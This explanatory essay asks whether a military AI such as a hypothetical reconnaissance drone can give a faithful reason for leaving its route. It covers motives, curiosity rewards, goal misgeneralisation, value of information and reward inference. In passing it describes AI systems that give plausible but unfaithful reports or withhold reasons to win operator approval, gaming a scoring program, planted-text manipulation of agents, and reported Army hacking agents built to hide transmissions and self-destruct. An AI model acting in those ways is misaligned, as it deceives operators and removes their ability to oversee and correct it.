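# Whether a Military AI Can Explain Why It Acted, and How Its Explanations Can Be Checked

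## What is being asked when a military machine is asked why it acted?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise objects in video, steer vehicles, suggest targets and carry out tasks on computer networks. When one of these systems does something that nobody ordered, its operators need to know why so they can decide whether to keep using it. If someone has been harmed, an inquiry will need to know too. Some systems can produce an explanation, in a status message or in fluent English, but it may not give the reasons on which the system acted.

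In a hypothetical case, an army sends a reconnaissance drone to survey a road. Partway along, the drone leaves its route, circles a building and transmits the message "checking possible threat". Nobody told it to inspect buildings. The operator has the message, the flight track and the video, and asks why the drone left the road.

### Cause, motive and justification

Suppose the drone's log shows that its image-recognition software gave a shape on the roof a high threat score, and that the route planner then added a loop around the building. Those events caused the detour, at least in part. The low sun that cast an odd shadow across the roof was also a cause, and so was last month's software update, if it lowered the score at which the planner reacts. The operator could know all of these causes without knowing the purpose of the detour.

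To ask what an action was for is to ask about its motive. For an inquiry, a motive is a goal or valued outcome that helped produce the action, so that changing the motive would have changed the action. The drone's log is consistent with three different motives for circling the building. The drone might have been trying to protect the troops who will use the road. It might have been trying to find as many threats as possible, because its developers scored it on that in training. Or it might have been drawn to unfamiliar things, whether or not they were threats, because its training rewarded looking at them.

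A justification is a reason that would make the action right or lawful, whether or not that reason caused the action. If the building held a weapon that covered the road, there was a good reason to inspect it, even if the drone went there for the sake of novelty. There may also have been reasons against the detour. The mission orders may have forbidden it, and the drone left a stretch of road unwatched while it circled.

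Philosophers of action make much the same distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates them with Othello, who kills Desdemona in the false belief that she has been unfaithful. Nothing justifies the killing. Her supposed infidelity motivates Othello, and the fact that he believes in it explains the killing. The entry also describes a dispute that would apply to the drone if the shape on the roof was a water tank. "Objectivists" hold that reasons depend on the facts alone, so there was no threat and hence no such reason to go and look. "Perspectivists" hold that a reasonable but false belief can supply a reason, so a drone with good grounds for its high score had one. An operator who asks whether the detour was justified should know which view of reasons he has in mind.

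"Checking possible threat" could answer any of the three questions. It might describe the software event that set off the detour, the goal the detour served, or a consideration the operator is likely to accept. It might also answer a fourth question, "why do you think there is a threat?", which calls for evidence. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar confusion in lending: "why did the system deny me credit" is a different question from "why am I not credit-worthy", and even data scientists with experience of causal inference have trouble keeping the two apart. In the drone's case, the operator needs facts about the building to judge whether there is a threat, and facts about the drone to learn why it made the detour.

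### Four kinds of system

The drone's design determines what could serve as a reason inside it. Military AI comes in several forms, and operators ask all of them the same "why?"

A perception network turns sensor data into labels or scores. It is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights that developers adjust using examples. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an explainer that sets real technology in a fictional attack, describes how such networks identify objects in satellite images, radar images and drone feeds. The US Army wants to fit its planned XM30 infantry fighting vehicle with AI sensors that detect and track enemy drones in real time, according to a summary of a US Government Accountability Office report in Argumenty i Fakty's *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*. A perception network could hold a reason to believe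 something, such as that an object is a launcher, as a score or a pattern of internal activity. The system's goal is usually in the rule that connects scores to actions, but it can also partly shape the network. For example, developers who penalise missed threats more heavily than false alarms produce a network that is more likely to classify objects as threats.

How much of the explanation lies in the machine also depends on what the weapon does with the label. *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Salmanowitz, 2018) contrasts homing munitions, which follow a target that a person chose before launch, with loitering munitions, which can search for, select and attack a target without human intervention. The question "why this target?" is therefore for a person if the munition is homing and for the machine if it is loitering.

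A control policy maps what a system senses to what it does next. Developers can train one in a simulator that assigns each result a numerical reward, adjusting the policy to increase the total reward it can expect. There is little public documentation of such policies on fielded weapons. Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender* describes the nearest example, an experiment in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran simulated air combat between AI agents and seasoned pilots. A reward-trained policy need not contain any statement of its goal. The reward shapes the policy during training, and what remains afterward is a set of dispositions, perhaps with internal estimates of how well each option will turn out. The policy also may not have learned the goal its developers intended. A drone rewarded for finding vehicles may have learned to seek out courtyards because the simulator put the vehicles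 there.

A decision support system recommends or ranks options for a human who decides. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas) describes the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that identifies potential targets and moves them into a workflow for military leaders to consider. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reports on a newer tool for the same kind of work. The software's reasons for ranking a target first are the factors in the ranking and their weights, and these may differ from the commander's reasons for approving the target. If the drone had circled the building because an operator clicked "accept" on a suggested detour, an investigator would have to ask both why the software suggested the detour and why the operator accepted it.

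An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. In a language-model agent, a program that learned to produce text from large amounts of writing chooses the actions, and other software carries out the commands it writes. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Capt. Ryan Hetrick of the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force describes an AI agent that his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division and that cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. A language-model agent can hold a reason in words, either in its instructions or in its chain of thought, which is the text it writes for itself before it answers or acts. It can also hold a reason in its weights, where no sentence corresponds to it. Of these four kinds of system, it is the most able to answer "why?" in conversation, so its answers are the easiest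 to mistake for knowledge of why it acted.

A real drone might combine several of these parts, with a perception network scoring the roof, a language model planning the detour and a control policy flying the circle. The message may then come from a different part than the motive.

### Having a reason and acting on it

Most of this question depends on the American philosopher Donald Davidson's distinction between having a reason for an action and acting because of it. In 1963 he argued that a person's reason for acting consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind, and that the two together cause the action. *Davidson’s “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”* (Speaks, 2004) sets out his main argument, which is that someone can have a reason for doing a thing, and do it, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it". Davidson saw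 no way to explain acting because of a reason without causation.

If the drone's memory held an intelligence report listing the building as a suspected weapons store, the drone had an excellent reason to circle it. But finding the report in memory does not show whether the drone acted on that reason. A counterfactual test, which reruns the same situation with one factor changed, would provide evidence. If the drone still circles the building after the investigator deletes the report, the report was probably not why it circled.

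Causation alone is not quite enough, as Davidson saw. In an example that Speaks quotes, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope, and the thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. The want caused the loosening, but he did not let go in order to be rid of the man. Similarly, a drone's goal of finding threats might make its image software load the processor so heavily that it overheats and the drone drifts off course. Without that goal the drone would not have drifted, but it did not leave the road to look for threats. One repair, which Speaks mentions, is to require that the reason keep guiding the movement. If a gust pushes the drone away and it corrects back towards the building, the case that it had a motive is much stronger.

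Some philosophers reject the causal account. In *Why are people often rational?*, Capraru writes that several of them have met Davidson's challenge, but defends the causal account on different grounds, arguing that people often do what they have reason to do, which would be a staggering coincidence if their reasons did not cause their actions. An investigator can test whether a reason made a difference to what the drone did, even if this debate is unsettled.

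### Whether a machine can have a motive at all

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of "Why?" applies, the sense that asks for the agent's reason for acting. An agent who answers "I did not know I was doing that" rejects the question, while one who answers "For no particular reason" accepts it and reports having no further reason to give. Since one action has many descriptions, an agent may know what it is doing under some of them and not under others. A drone that circled a building, for example, may also have revealed to the people inside that the army was interested in them. If nothing in the drone represented that effect, "Why did you alert them?" has no answer that gives the drone's reason, though "Why did you circle?" may have one.

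Anscombe also provides support for the main objection to this inquiry, that machines have causes and no motives. She held that a motive is not a cause. In her account, people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves, and the "Why?" question draws on that knowledge. A drone seems to have nothing similar. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, contrasts "Why did he leave his wife?" with "Why did the leaf fall off the tree?", which is only about causes. On the objector's view, asking why a drone acted is like asking why the leaf fell. Speaks also notes a weakness in Anscombe's account, which is that self-deceived people act intentionally but are wrong about why. If people can have motives that they misreport, a machine's inability to report a motive correctly does not show that it has none.

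*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) offered a more permissive view. One can predict a system's behaviour from its physical make-up (the physical stance) or by assuming it will work as its makers designed it (the design stance). Where both are impractical, one can take the intentional stance, which means treating the system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett claimed that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense. He applied the strategy to a thermostat and to a chess computer that declines to take a knight because it "knows" it would lose a rook. In another passage, quoted in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011), he treated the stance's success as a pragmatic matter that one can settle without asking whether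 the object really has beliefs.

A description that fits a drone's behaviour can help an operator predict what it will do next, but it is too loose to explain why the drone acted, because it may correspond to nothing that produced the behaviour. Dennett's examples of such descriptions include apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that it is spring. He also reported a remark about a chess program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early", although the program contained no such instruction. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, showed how this could happen. Suppose the program considers its lesser pieces first and moves on to the queen only when it finds no acceptable move. Suppose also that its scoring routine favours aggressive moves, which are scarce in the opening. The lesser pieces keep failing the test, so the program moves its queen. It has no goal of bringing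 the queen out early, and the early queen moves are a side effect of scoring aggressive moves highly.

A functional definition of motive gets this case right and is enough for an inquiry. By that definition, a motive is whatever played the part of a goal in producing the action, and the investigator checks that changing it changes the action. In Cummins's example, lowering the weight on aggression would keep the queen at home, so that weight is the motive to report. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) takes a related approach to intention, with definitions that apply to reward-trained systems and language agents, within models that represent decisions and causal dependence together. A machine can have a motive in this functional sense without feeling anything. The definition also gives a thermostat a very thin kind of motive, since changing the temperature setting changes what the boiler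 does. That seems acceptable, because nothing about blame follows from it. As Salmanowitz notes, the US Defense Department's manual on the law of war places obligations on persons and not on weapons.

The functional definition needs to be applied carefully when either of two goals would have been enough to produce the action. Suppose the drone's goal of finding threats and its goal of seeking novelty would each have led it to circle the building. Removing only one goal would not prevent the detour, so an investigator who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither explained it.

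Even a complete record of the computation would not make talk of motives unnecessary. In *Two Black Boxes* (Dennett, 1992), a fable about scientists who take apart a pair of machines, the scientists can explain every microscopic step of causation inside a computer. An investigator with a record like that for the drone would have billions of operations and no short answer to the operator's question. To predict what the drone will do at the next village, he still needs to know which goals and which features of the scene led it to act as it did.

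### How a reason goes unreported

A motive can exist and never reach the operator, and the remedy depends on what stopped it.

The system may have no channel for reporting why it acted. If the drone can transmit only a fixed list of twenty status messages, "checking possible threat" may be the closest to its actual reason, and making the system more honest would not make the report more accurate. Sometimes the people who commission a system deliberately limit what it reports. For *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (2026), Biddle obtained documents on US Army plans for AI agents that would hack adversaries. According to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026), which summarises his reporting, the agents are meant to report back as little as possible, hide any necessary transmissions and destroy themselves when their work is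 done. It is not known whether the programme has produced a working tool. If it does, a commander who wants to ask an agent why it attacked one machine and not another may find that it left no messages or logs and has already destroyed itself.

The system may be able to send messages but have no access to the reason it acted. Cummins distinguishes between representing a rule and executing it. A program can execute "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen" without being able to reason about that rule or report it. The drone's planner might likewise execute a threshold that its developers set for open country and that, in a village, makes the aircraft inspect every second roof. The part of the drone that writes messages has no record of the threshold or of where it came from. Someone has to examine the system from outside, because a better radio, a larger vocabulary or an order to be candid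 would not supply the missing information.

A system may also have both the channel and the access but withhold the reason. Martens and colleagues describe a bank that tells a rejected applicant that a higher income, a longer job tenure and a smaller loan would have secured approval, but intentionally does not tell her that being male would have done so too. Everything the bank tells her is true. For a machine to withhold a reason in this way, something in it must favour the omission, for instance because its training rewarded reports that operators approved of. Withholding therefore points to a second motive, behind the report. An investigator can look for this motive in the same way as for the first, by changing what the system stands to gain from the report and seeing whether the report changes.

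These cases look the same to the operator. In each, the drone sends "checking possible threat" and the operator learns nothing about novelty, thresholds or rewards. Not all of these cases are deception, and more messages from the drone would not necessarily fix them.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Researchers on explainable AI distinguish two qualities that an operator is apt to confuse, faithfulness and plausibility. A faithful explanation names the factors that produced the action, while a plausible one convinces the listener, whether or not it is faithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes the computer scientists Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, who contrast how convincing an interpretation is to humans with how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an interpretation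 can be convincing even when the model was wrong.

The drone's message is highly plausible because people expect a reconnaissance drone to look for threats. Its plausibility is poor evidence that it is true, since the operator would have found the message just as convincing if the drone had gone to look at an unusual roof. A faithful report, such as "image differs from stored images of this district by more than the set margin", might have been much less persuasive. The same caution applies to post hoc explanations, which the system or a separate method produces after the action. Martens and colleagues point out that many current methods use a second algorithm to explain the first, so the explanation comes from a program that did not make the decision. They give the example of a credit explanation that cites "employment stability" when the model does not use it. The applicant would have no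 reason to doubt this explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) that researchers should define and measure faithfulness separately from plausibility, and treat it as a matter of degree. Full faithfulness is nearly impossible, and a critic can almost always find a counterexample. A measure of degree also suits the drone better than a verdict of true or false. If the drone approached the building partly because of the threat score and partly because of novelty, "checking possible threat" is partly faithful, and the operator needs to know how much it leaves out.

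## What makes a machine look into things nobody asked it to?

If the drone circled the building partly for the sake of novelty, then its decision-making gave novelty some weight, although its orders never mentioned it. Its developers may have deliberately trained it this way by rewarding it for finding unfamiliar things. A drone without such a reward might also leave the road, because looking at the building would help it file a correct report. A drone with no curiosity could also fly the same path because it learned the wrong goal in training or received false data about where it is or what it sees.

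### A reward for novelty

Training by reward works badly when rewards are rare. A drone that earns a point only for finding a hidden launcher may fly thousands of simulated missions without earning one, which leaves the training process nothing to reinforce. One remedy is an intrinsic reward, a training reward for novelty or learning that developers add to the reward for the task:

total reward = task reward + b × novelty

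The number b sets the weight given to novelty. The simplest way to measure novelty is to count visits. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier methods that give the agent a bonus of 1/n or 1/√n for a state it has visited n times. Counting fails with camera images, because almost every frame is different and would count as a first visit.

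A maze experiment shows why developers use these rewards. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) placed agents in a simulated maze of nine rooms, with one reward in the room farthest from the start. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it. With a curiosity reward added, they typically learned to reach it every time. The same study trained agents on curiosity alone, and these scored more points than a randomly acting agent in at least 70% of 48 Atari games. The researchers suggest this may be partly because game designers use new sights to lead players towards the goal. War zones are not designed this way, so the most unfamiliar building may not be the most important one.

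### Three measures of novelty

For images, developers can replace the count with a prediction. The system predicts what it will observe next, and the size of its error is the bonus. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, built this in several steps. One network condenses the current image into a list of numbers, its features. A second network, the forward model, takes those features and the agent's chosen action and predicts the features of the next image. The agent then acts, and the first network computes the features of the image that actually follows. The bonus is

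curiosity reward = (η/2) × (distance between predicted and actual features)²

where η is a scaling factor that plays the part of b. Training also adjusts the forward model to reduce its error, so a sight that the model can learn to predict earns less each time.

Pathak and colleagues had their agent predict features instead of pixels so that it would not get stuck watching unpredictable things, such as leaves moving in a breeze. No model can predict where each leaf will be, so an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels would watch the leaves indefinitely. They trained the features on a side task, working out from two successive images which action the agent had taken between them. Leaves do not help with that task, so the features need not record them. As Burda and colleagues point out in the maze study, however, the features may also leave out important things that the agent cannot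 immediately affect. For a reconnaissance drone, these might include a parked launcher.

Burda and colleagues introduced random network distillation, which gives an agent a bonus for seeing unfamiliar images without having to predict the future. A target network, whose random weights never change, turns each image into an arbitrary list of numbers. A predictor network learns to reproduce those numbers by training on the images the agent has seen. The bonus is the predictor's squared error, which is small on familiar images and large on unfamiliar ones. To check that the error tracks novelty, the researchers trained predictors on images of handwritten zeros mixed with a varying number of images of another digit. The more examples of the other digit a predictor had trained on, the smaller its error on new images of that digit.

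Agents with the bonus averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. The same training algorithm without the bonus averaged 2,497, and an average human scores 4,753. According to *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023), the method has two serious drawbacks: it needs a properly initialised random network, and its bonus disappears as the predictor adapts. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) proposes a successor that samples the target's output from a distribution, partly to make the bonus more consistent.

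A third measure rewards the reduction in error and ignores its size. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had rewarded prediction error in his own systems in 1990, and changed this a year later because such a system would concentrate on whatever it could never predict. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, sets out the alternative, usually called learning progress:

curiosity reward = error before learning − error after learning

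In his more general version, the reward is the number of bits the system saves when it finds a shorter way to encode everything it has observed. It gets no reward for watching a dark room, where there is nothing left to learn, or a screen of white noise, which has no pattern to learn. Learning progress is hard to measure, however. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to measure it, and Burda and colleagues judged such methods hard to scale up.

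### The building and the flickering screen

Suppose the drone earns 1 point for continuing along the road and 0.1 × prediction error for another pass over the building, and it always takes the option that earns more immediately. The prediction error at the building starts at 15, so a pass earns 1.5 points and the drone circles. The predictor trains on the new images, and its error falls to 7.5. Another pass would now earn only 0.75 points, so the drone returns to the road, and the operator sees a single loop with no explanation.

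Farther on, the drone passes a shop window with a flickering screen. The images never repeat and follow no pattern the drone could learn, so the error stays at 15 however long it watches. Every pass earns a reward of 1.5, and the drone stays unless something outside the reward, such as a low battery, makes it leave. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

Rewarding the drone for learning progress, or how much its error falls, would solve this. With a weight of 0.2, the first pass over the building earns 0.2 × (15 − 7.5) = 1.5. If the error halves again, a second pass earns 0.75, so the drone still makes one loop. At the screen the error does not fall, so a pass earns nothing. But the drone has to estimate the fall in error before it decides, which has proved difficult.

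Burda and colleagues tested this problem by adding a television to their maze, along with an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, but in long runs some agents eventually reached the goal consistently, so the effect was less absolute than in the drone example. One group of agents used features of the kind Pathak and colleagues had designed to filter out noise. The filter may have failed because the agent's own action changed the channel, so the agent could influence the noise. People near a road could have the same effect on a drone. If they scatter whenever it flies low, their movements are unpredictable but caused by the drone, so a filter that discards only what the drone cannot influence would not discard them.

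The problem also appears without a television. In Montezuma's Revenge, Burda and colleagues saw an agent with a prediction-error reward move back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated an action at random, so the agent could never predict whether one more step would take it through the doorway. Random network distillation avoids this because the target it predicts is never random, but agents trained with it kept returning to danger once they had collected every reward they could reliably get. For example, they jumped back and forth over a moving skull. The researchers suggest that dangerous situations are hard to reach, so they stay rare in the agent's experience. A drone trained this way might be drawn to places where aircraft rarely survive long.

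The arithmetic for the building assumes that the drone still computes the bonus and trains its predictor in flight. If the developers removed both before delivery, no one would find a novelty reward on board, but training may have left the drone with a tendency to circle unfamiliar roofs. If they kept the bonus but froze the predictor, the error at the building would stay at 15 and the drone would keep circling it as it did the screen. In all three cases, "checking possible threat" leaves out what caused the detour.

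### Looking because it helps the task

A drone can also investigate a building without any reward for novelty. The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do its task if it looks before it acts. Suppose the drone has to report the road as "clear" or "not clear", and that it puts the probability of an ambush at 0.3. Reporting "clear" scores +10 if true and −40 if false, and reporting "not clear" scores 0 in either case. Its options have these expected scores:

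- report "clear" without looking: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−40) = −5
- report "not clear" without looking: 0
- look first, then report correctly: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The best score without looking is 0, so a look that always reveals the truth is worth 7. If the fuel and time used by the detour take 2 off the score, the drone still gains 5 by making it. With a camera that reveals only 80% of ambushes but never raises a false alarm, the look is worth 4.6 before subtracting the detour.

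If the look is perfectly accurate and the detour carries a penalty of 2, the detour is worthwhile when the probability of an ambush is between 0.05 and 0.8. Below that range, the drone does better to report "clear" without looking, and above it, to report "not clear". Looking is useful only if it could change the report, however familiar or strange the building is. A drone of this kind would therefore inspect its thousandth identical farmhouse if the farmhouse might hide an ambush.

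The drone's motive here is to avoid the penalty for a false "clear". If the developers cut that penalty from 40 to 5, reporting "clear" without looking would score 5.5. Looking would add only 1.5, which is less than the points deducted for looking, so the drone would stay on the road. Avoiding the penalty is therefore a motive in the functional sense. "Checking possible threat" would be a fairly faithful report from this drone, although it would leave out the penalty that made the check worthwhile.

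Schmidhuber argues that developers do not have to program this calculation, because sufficiently general reward-maximising methods will discover curiosity by themselves to the extent that it helps them. He still recommends building it in, because learning it from scratch could take an enormous amount of computation. He also says that his approach ignores the possibility that curiosity does harm. An army could not ignore that possibility if the detour took the drone within range of air defences.

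Any useful information can have this kind of value, including information the people in charge would not want an agent to look for. For example, if a program scores an agent's work, the agent may get a higher score by learning how that program works.

### A wrongly learned goal

A drone can look curious because it is pursuing the wrong goal. Two goals may lead to exactly the same behaviour in training, so developers cannot tell from the rewards which one the system has learned. When conditions change so that the two goals require different behaviour, the system may competently pursue the one its developers did not intend. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

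The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies to a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), only the coin earned points, and during training it always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still went skilfully to the right-hand end and often missed the coin. They had learned to reach the end of the level, a proxy that had always earned them the full 10 points in training.

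The experimenters trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels, and found that agents were less likely to head for the wall as this variety increased. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that a modest amount of variety could be enough to prevent the problem. When coins appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training, the agent later collected them wherever they were in the level.

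The drone that left the road may have the same fault. If most of the threats in its simulator were hidden in flat-roofed buildings, it may have learned to circle flat roofs. Novelty plays no part in this behavior, though it can look like curiosity, so the drone would keep circling flat roofs after they became familiar. The message "checking possible threat" would describe the behavior the developers meant to train instead of the one the drone learned.

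The CoinRun agents that missed the coin had performed well until it was moved, so a good training record does not rule out such a mistake. But CoinRun is a small game, and it does not show how often a drone trained on varied terrain would make one.

### A misleading input

The drone may also correctly follow the intended goal but act on false information. If its satellite positioning is off by 80 metres, it may circle a building while its map shows it over the road. A faulty lens might put a dark mark on every roof, which the image software might classify as a launcher. An enemy could place a dummy weapon on the building to draw the drone away from the road. Someone could trick a language-model agent in a similar way by planting a sentence in a file it will read.

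The drone that misplaced itself was not trying to inspect the building, and the other two would have stayed on the road if their images had been accurate, though from outside all three detours look like an interest in the building. A drone's message may describe its motive accurately and be wrong only about the world, as in Othello's case. The remedy is to repair the lens, secure the data or train the image software to recognise dummies, because retraining the drone to investigate less would leave the fault in place. An investigator needs counterfactual tests to tell this cause from the other three, since the flight track alone does not distinguish them.

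### Language-model agents

Since 2025, researchers have adapted exploration rewards to language models, and some of these rewards have little to do with the world outside the model. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, trained models on mathematics problems with a bonus for answers to which the model assigned low probability. They also tried a bonus for disagreement among several networks that estimate how well an answer will turn out. The method added about 3 points on AIME, a demanding mathematics benchmark.

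To prevent a model from producing strange answers just to collect the bonus, Dai and colleagues capped it at a fraction of the task reward and reduced its weight as training went on. For the first kind of bonus, the combined reward is

total reward = task reward + ω × min(|task reward| / κ, α × surprise)

where ω is the weight that shrinks during training, κ sets the cap and α scales the surprise. If the drone's developers applied this cap to each pass, a pass over the flickering screen would earn no task reward and so no bonus, and the drone would fly on.

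Other methods are for agents that act in several steps. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) penalises any action that adds nothing to what the agent already knows. In practice, it compares text and penalises the agent when an observation exactly duplicates an earlier one. This discourages repetition but doesn't reward novelty, so an agent watching a noisy screen would avoid the penalty but get no reward for watching.

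*A²TGPO* (2026) comes closer to the value of information. Building on an earlier method, it scores each tool use by how much the result changes the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Trainers can compute this score only when they already know the answer, as they do for exercises but not for an unsurveyed road. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) uses curiosity to trigger searches rather than as a training reward. When an agent is uncertain in an unfamiliar app, its uncertainty triggers a search for outside information about the app.

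Researchers disagree about whether any of this counts as curiosity. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026), a position paper co-written by Schmidhuber, argues that current language-model agents explore at random. It describes a curious agent as one that predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions during the task, chooses actions for how much it expects them to improve its predictions, and keeps what it has learned after the original text is gone. The paper objects that the bonus in *CDE* measures the model's surprise at its own output and nothing about the environment.

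They describe three systems as closer to the goal, including WorldLLM, which keeps a set of written hypotheses about its environment and revises them as it acts. The version rewarded for learning progress did worse than the one rewarded for prediction error because progress was still hard to estimate, which is Schmidhuber's old difficulty.

One objection is that a language model's predictions improve during a task as its context fills with observations. Amayuelas and colleagues accept much of this, but answer that the improvement does not by itself guide what the agent does next and is lost with the context. Their standard is useful for research but stricter than an operator needs. An agent that opens a file because the contents might affect its answer has an information-seeking motive in the functional sense, even if it remembers nothing the next day.

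Some experiments suggest that language-model agents investigate too little. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) planted complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks and recorded whether agents used them. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in 79–81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37–50%. In AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, they saw documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in over 90% of attempts but used it in fewer than 7%.

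When Engländer and colleagues raised one model's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of Terminal-Bench runs in which it used the solution rose from 11% to 37%. Agents given a dedicated file-editing tool were less likely to examine a solution they had found. Changing an agent's tools or settings for other reasons might therefore also affect how readily it looks into unexpected things.

The study used only three models, none of them among the strongest of 2026. Counting commands also cannot show whether an agent ignored a labelled solution from lack of interest or because using it resembles cheating. Still, the results make curiosity a poor default explanation for why a language-model agent leaves its task. If such an agent planned the drone's detour, the first things to check are its instructions, its tools and the text it had just read.

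### Military use

Defence-linked researchers have used curiosity rewards in simulation. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley and Highnam, 2024) describes the agent that won the first CAGE Challenge, a competition to defend a simulated network of 13 computers. The agent's controller chooses between two sub-agents, each trained with the curiosity module of Pathak and colleagues against a different attacker. Curiosity improved one sub-agent's reward "by nearly double". All scores in the game are penalties, so the sub-agent presumably lost about half as many points. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, funded the programme that supported the work.

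*Amplifying the Imitation Effect for Reinforcement Learning of UCAV's Mission Execution* (2019) combined random network distillation with imitation of the agent's own past successes to train an unmanned combat aircraft for a mission. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning based Low-Level Flight Control* (2023) used a prediction-error reward to train a controller that sets a quadcopter's motor speeds, with no stated military purpose. Other military research uses no such reward. *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026) rewards a drone only for progress towards the target, and penalises it for coming within enemy range, leaving the assigned airspace and staying under attack too long. A drone trained this way would gain nothing for novelty and would lose points for a detour that took it outside its airspace.

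There appears to be no public record of a fielded military system trained with a curiosity reward. This is weak evidence that none exists, because armed forces and their suppliers seldom publish the rewards they train on. An operator can ask a drone's developers, who will know whether they used one. If they did not, the detour could still be a useful look, the result of a wrongly learned goal, or a response to a misleading input, since all three can happen with an ordinary task reward.

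## Can a machine's motive be established from its behaviour?

Four explanations fit the drone's flight track: it was rewarded for novelty, the look served its task, it had learned an attraction to flat roofs, or its position reading was false. Since the late 1990s, computer scientists have studied how to infer a machine's goals from its behaviour. Their results show that an operator cannot choose among these explanations by collecting more tracks, unless the operator also adds assumptions or deliberately changes the drone's situation.

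### Inferring a reward by watching

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a reward to produce behaviour, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. It assumes that the behaviour earns as much reward as possible and searches for a reward that would make this true. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gives three algorithms for the search and describes the main obstacle, which is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. In the extreme case, the reward is zero for everything. Every policy then earns the same total and is therefore optimal, including a policy of leaving the road to circle a building.

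Ng and Russell exclude such answers by preferring a reward under which the observed behaviour outscores the alternatives by as much as possible. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they also add a penalty that favours rewards that are zero in all but a few states. For the drone, this might produce a reward only for being near that building. The algorithm now gives a single answer, but that answer depends on the analyst's preference for simple rewards, and the operator learns little more from it than from the flight track.

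Even a sensible reward has endless equivalents. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the best policy stays the same if one adds a term of this form:

new reward = old reward + g × F(next state) − F(state)

Here g is the discount factor, a number below 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step it has to wait, and F is any function that gives each state a number. Suppose F is 10 near the building and 0 everywhere else, and g is 0.9. Flying from the road to the building earns a bonus of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Each further step there earns −1, and returning to the road earns −10. If the drone arrives, circles for one step and leaves, the discounted bonuses add up to 9 − 0.9 − 8.1 = 0. They also add up to 0 if it circles for ever or never leaves the road. The terms cancel along any path, except for an amount that depends only on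 where the drone starts.

Developers add terms like this to guide training, so an investigator might find "9 points for reaching a building" in their files and mistake it for the motive. If the drone learned the best policy, the bonus is not a motive by the functional definition, because deleting it would not change that policy. Ng and colleagues also showed that only changes of this kind, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number, are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged in every environment.

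Other changes to the reward preserve behaviour in one environment but alter it in another, which can badly mislead an operator. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that reward can be shifted between the possible outcomes of an action as long as the average stays the same. Suppose that one roof in ten hides a launcher. A drone that earns 10 points per launcher found and a drone that earns 1 point per roof inspected both expect 1 point from each inspection, so the same flight plan is best for both, and an operator could not tell them apart however long they watched. In a district that the drones know to be free of launchers, the first has no reason to inspect anything, while the second goes on inspecting roofs.

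According to Skalse and colleagues, this ambiguity remains even with unlimited data, but it matters only if the rewards that fit the data lead to different results in their intended use. An operator can therefore ignore it if he will fly the drone only over the same district. If he plans to send the drone elsewhere, he would learn more by watching it in several places, since data from several tasks reduce the ambiguity.

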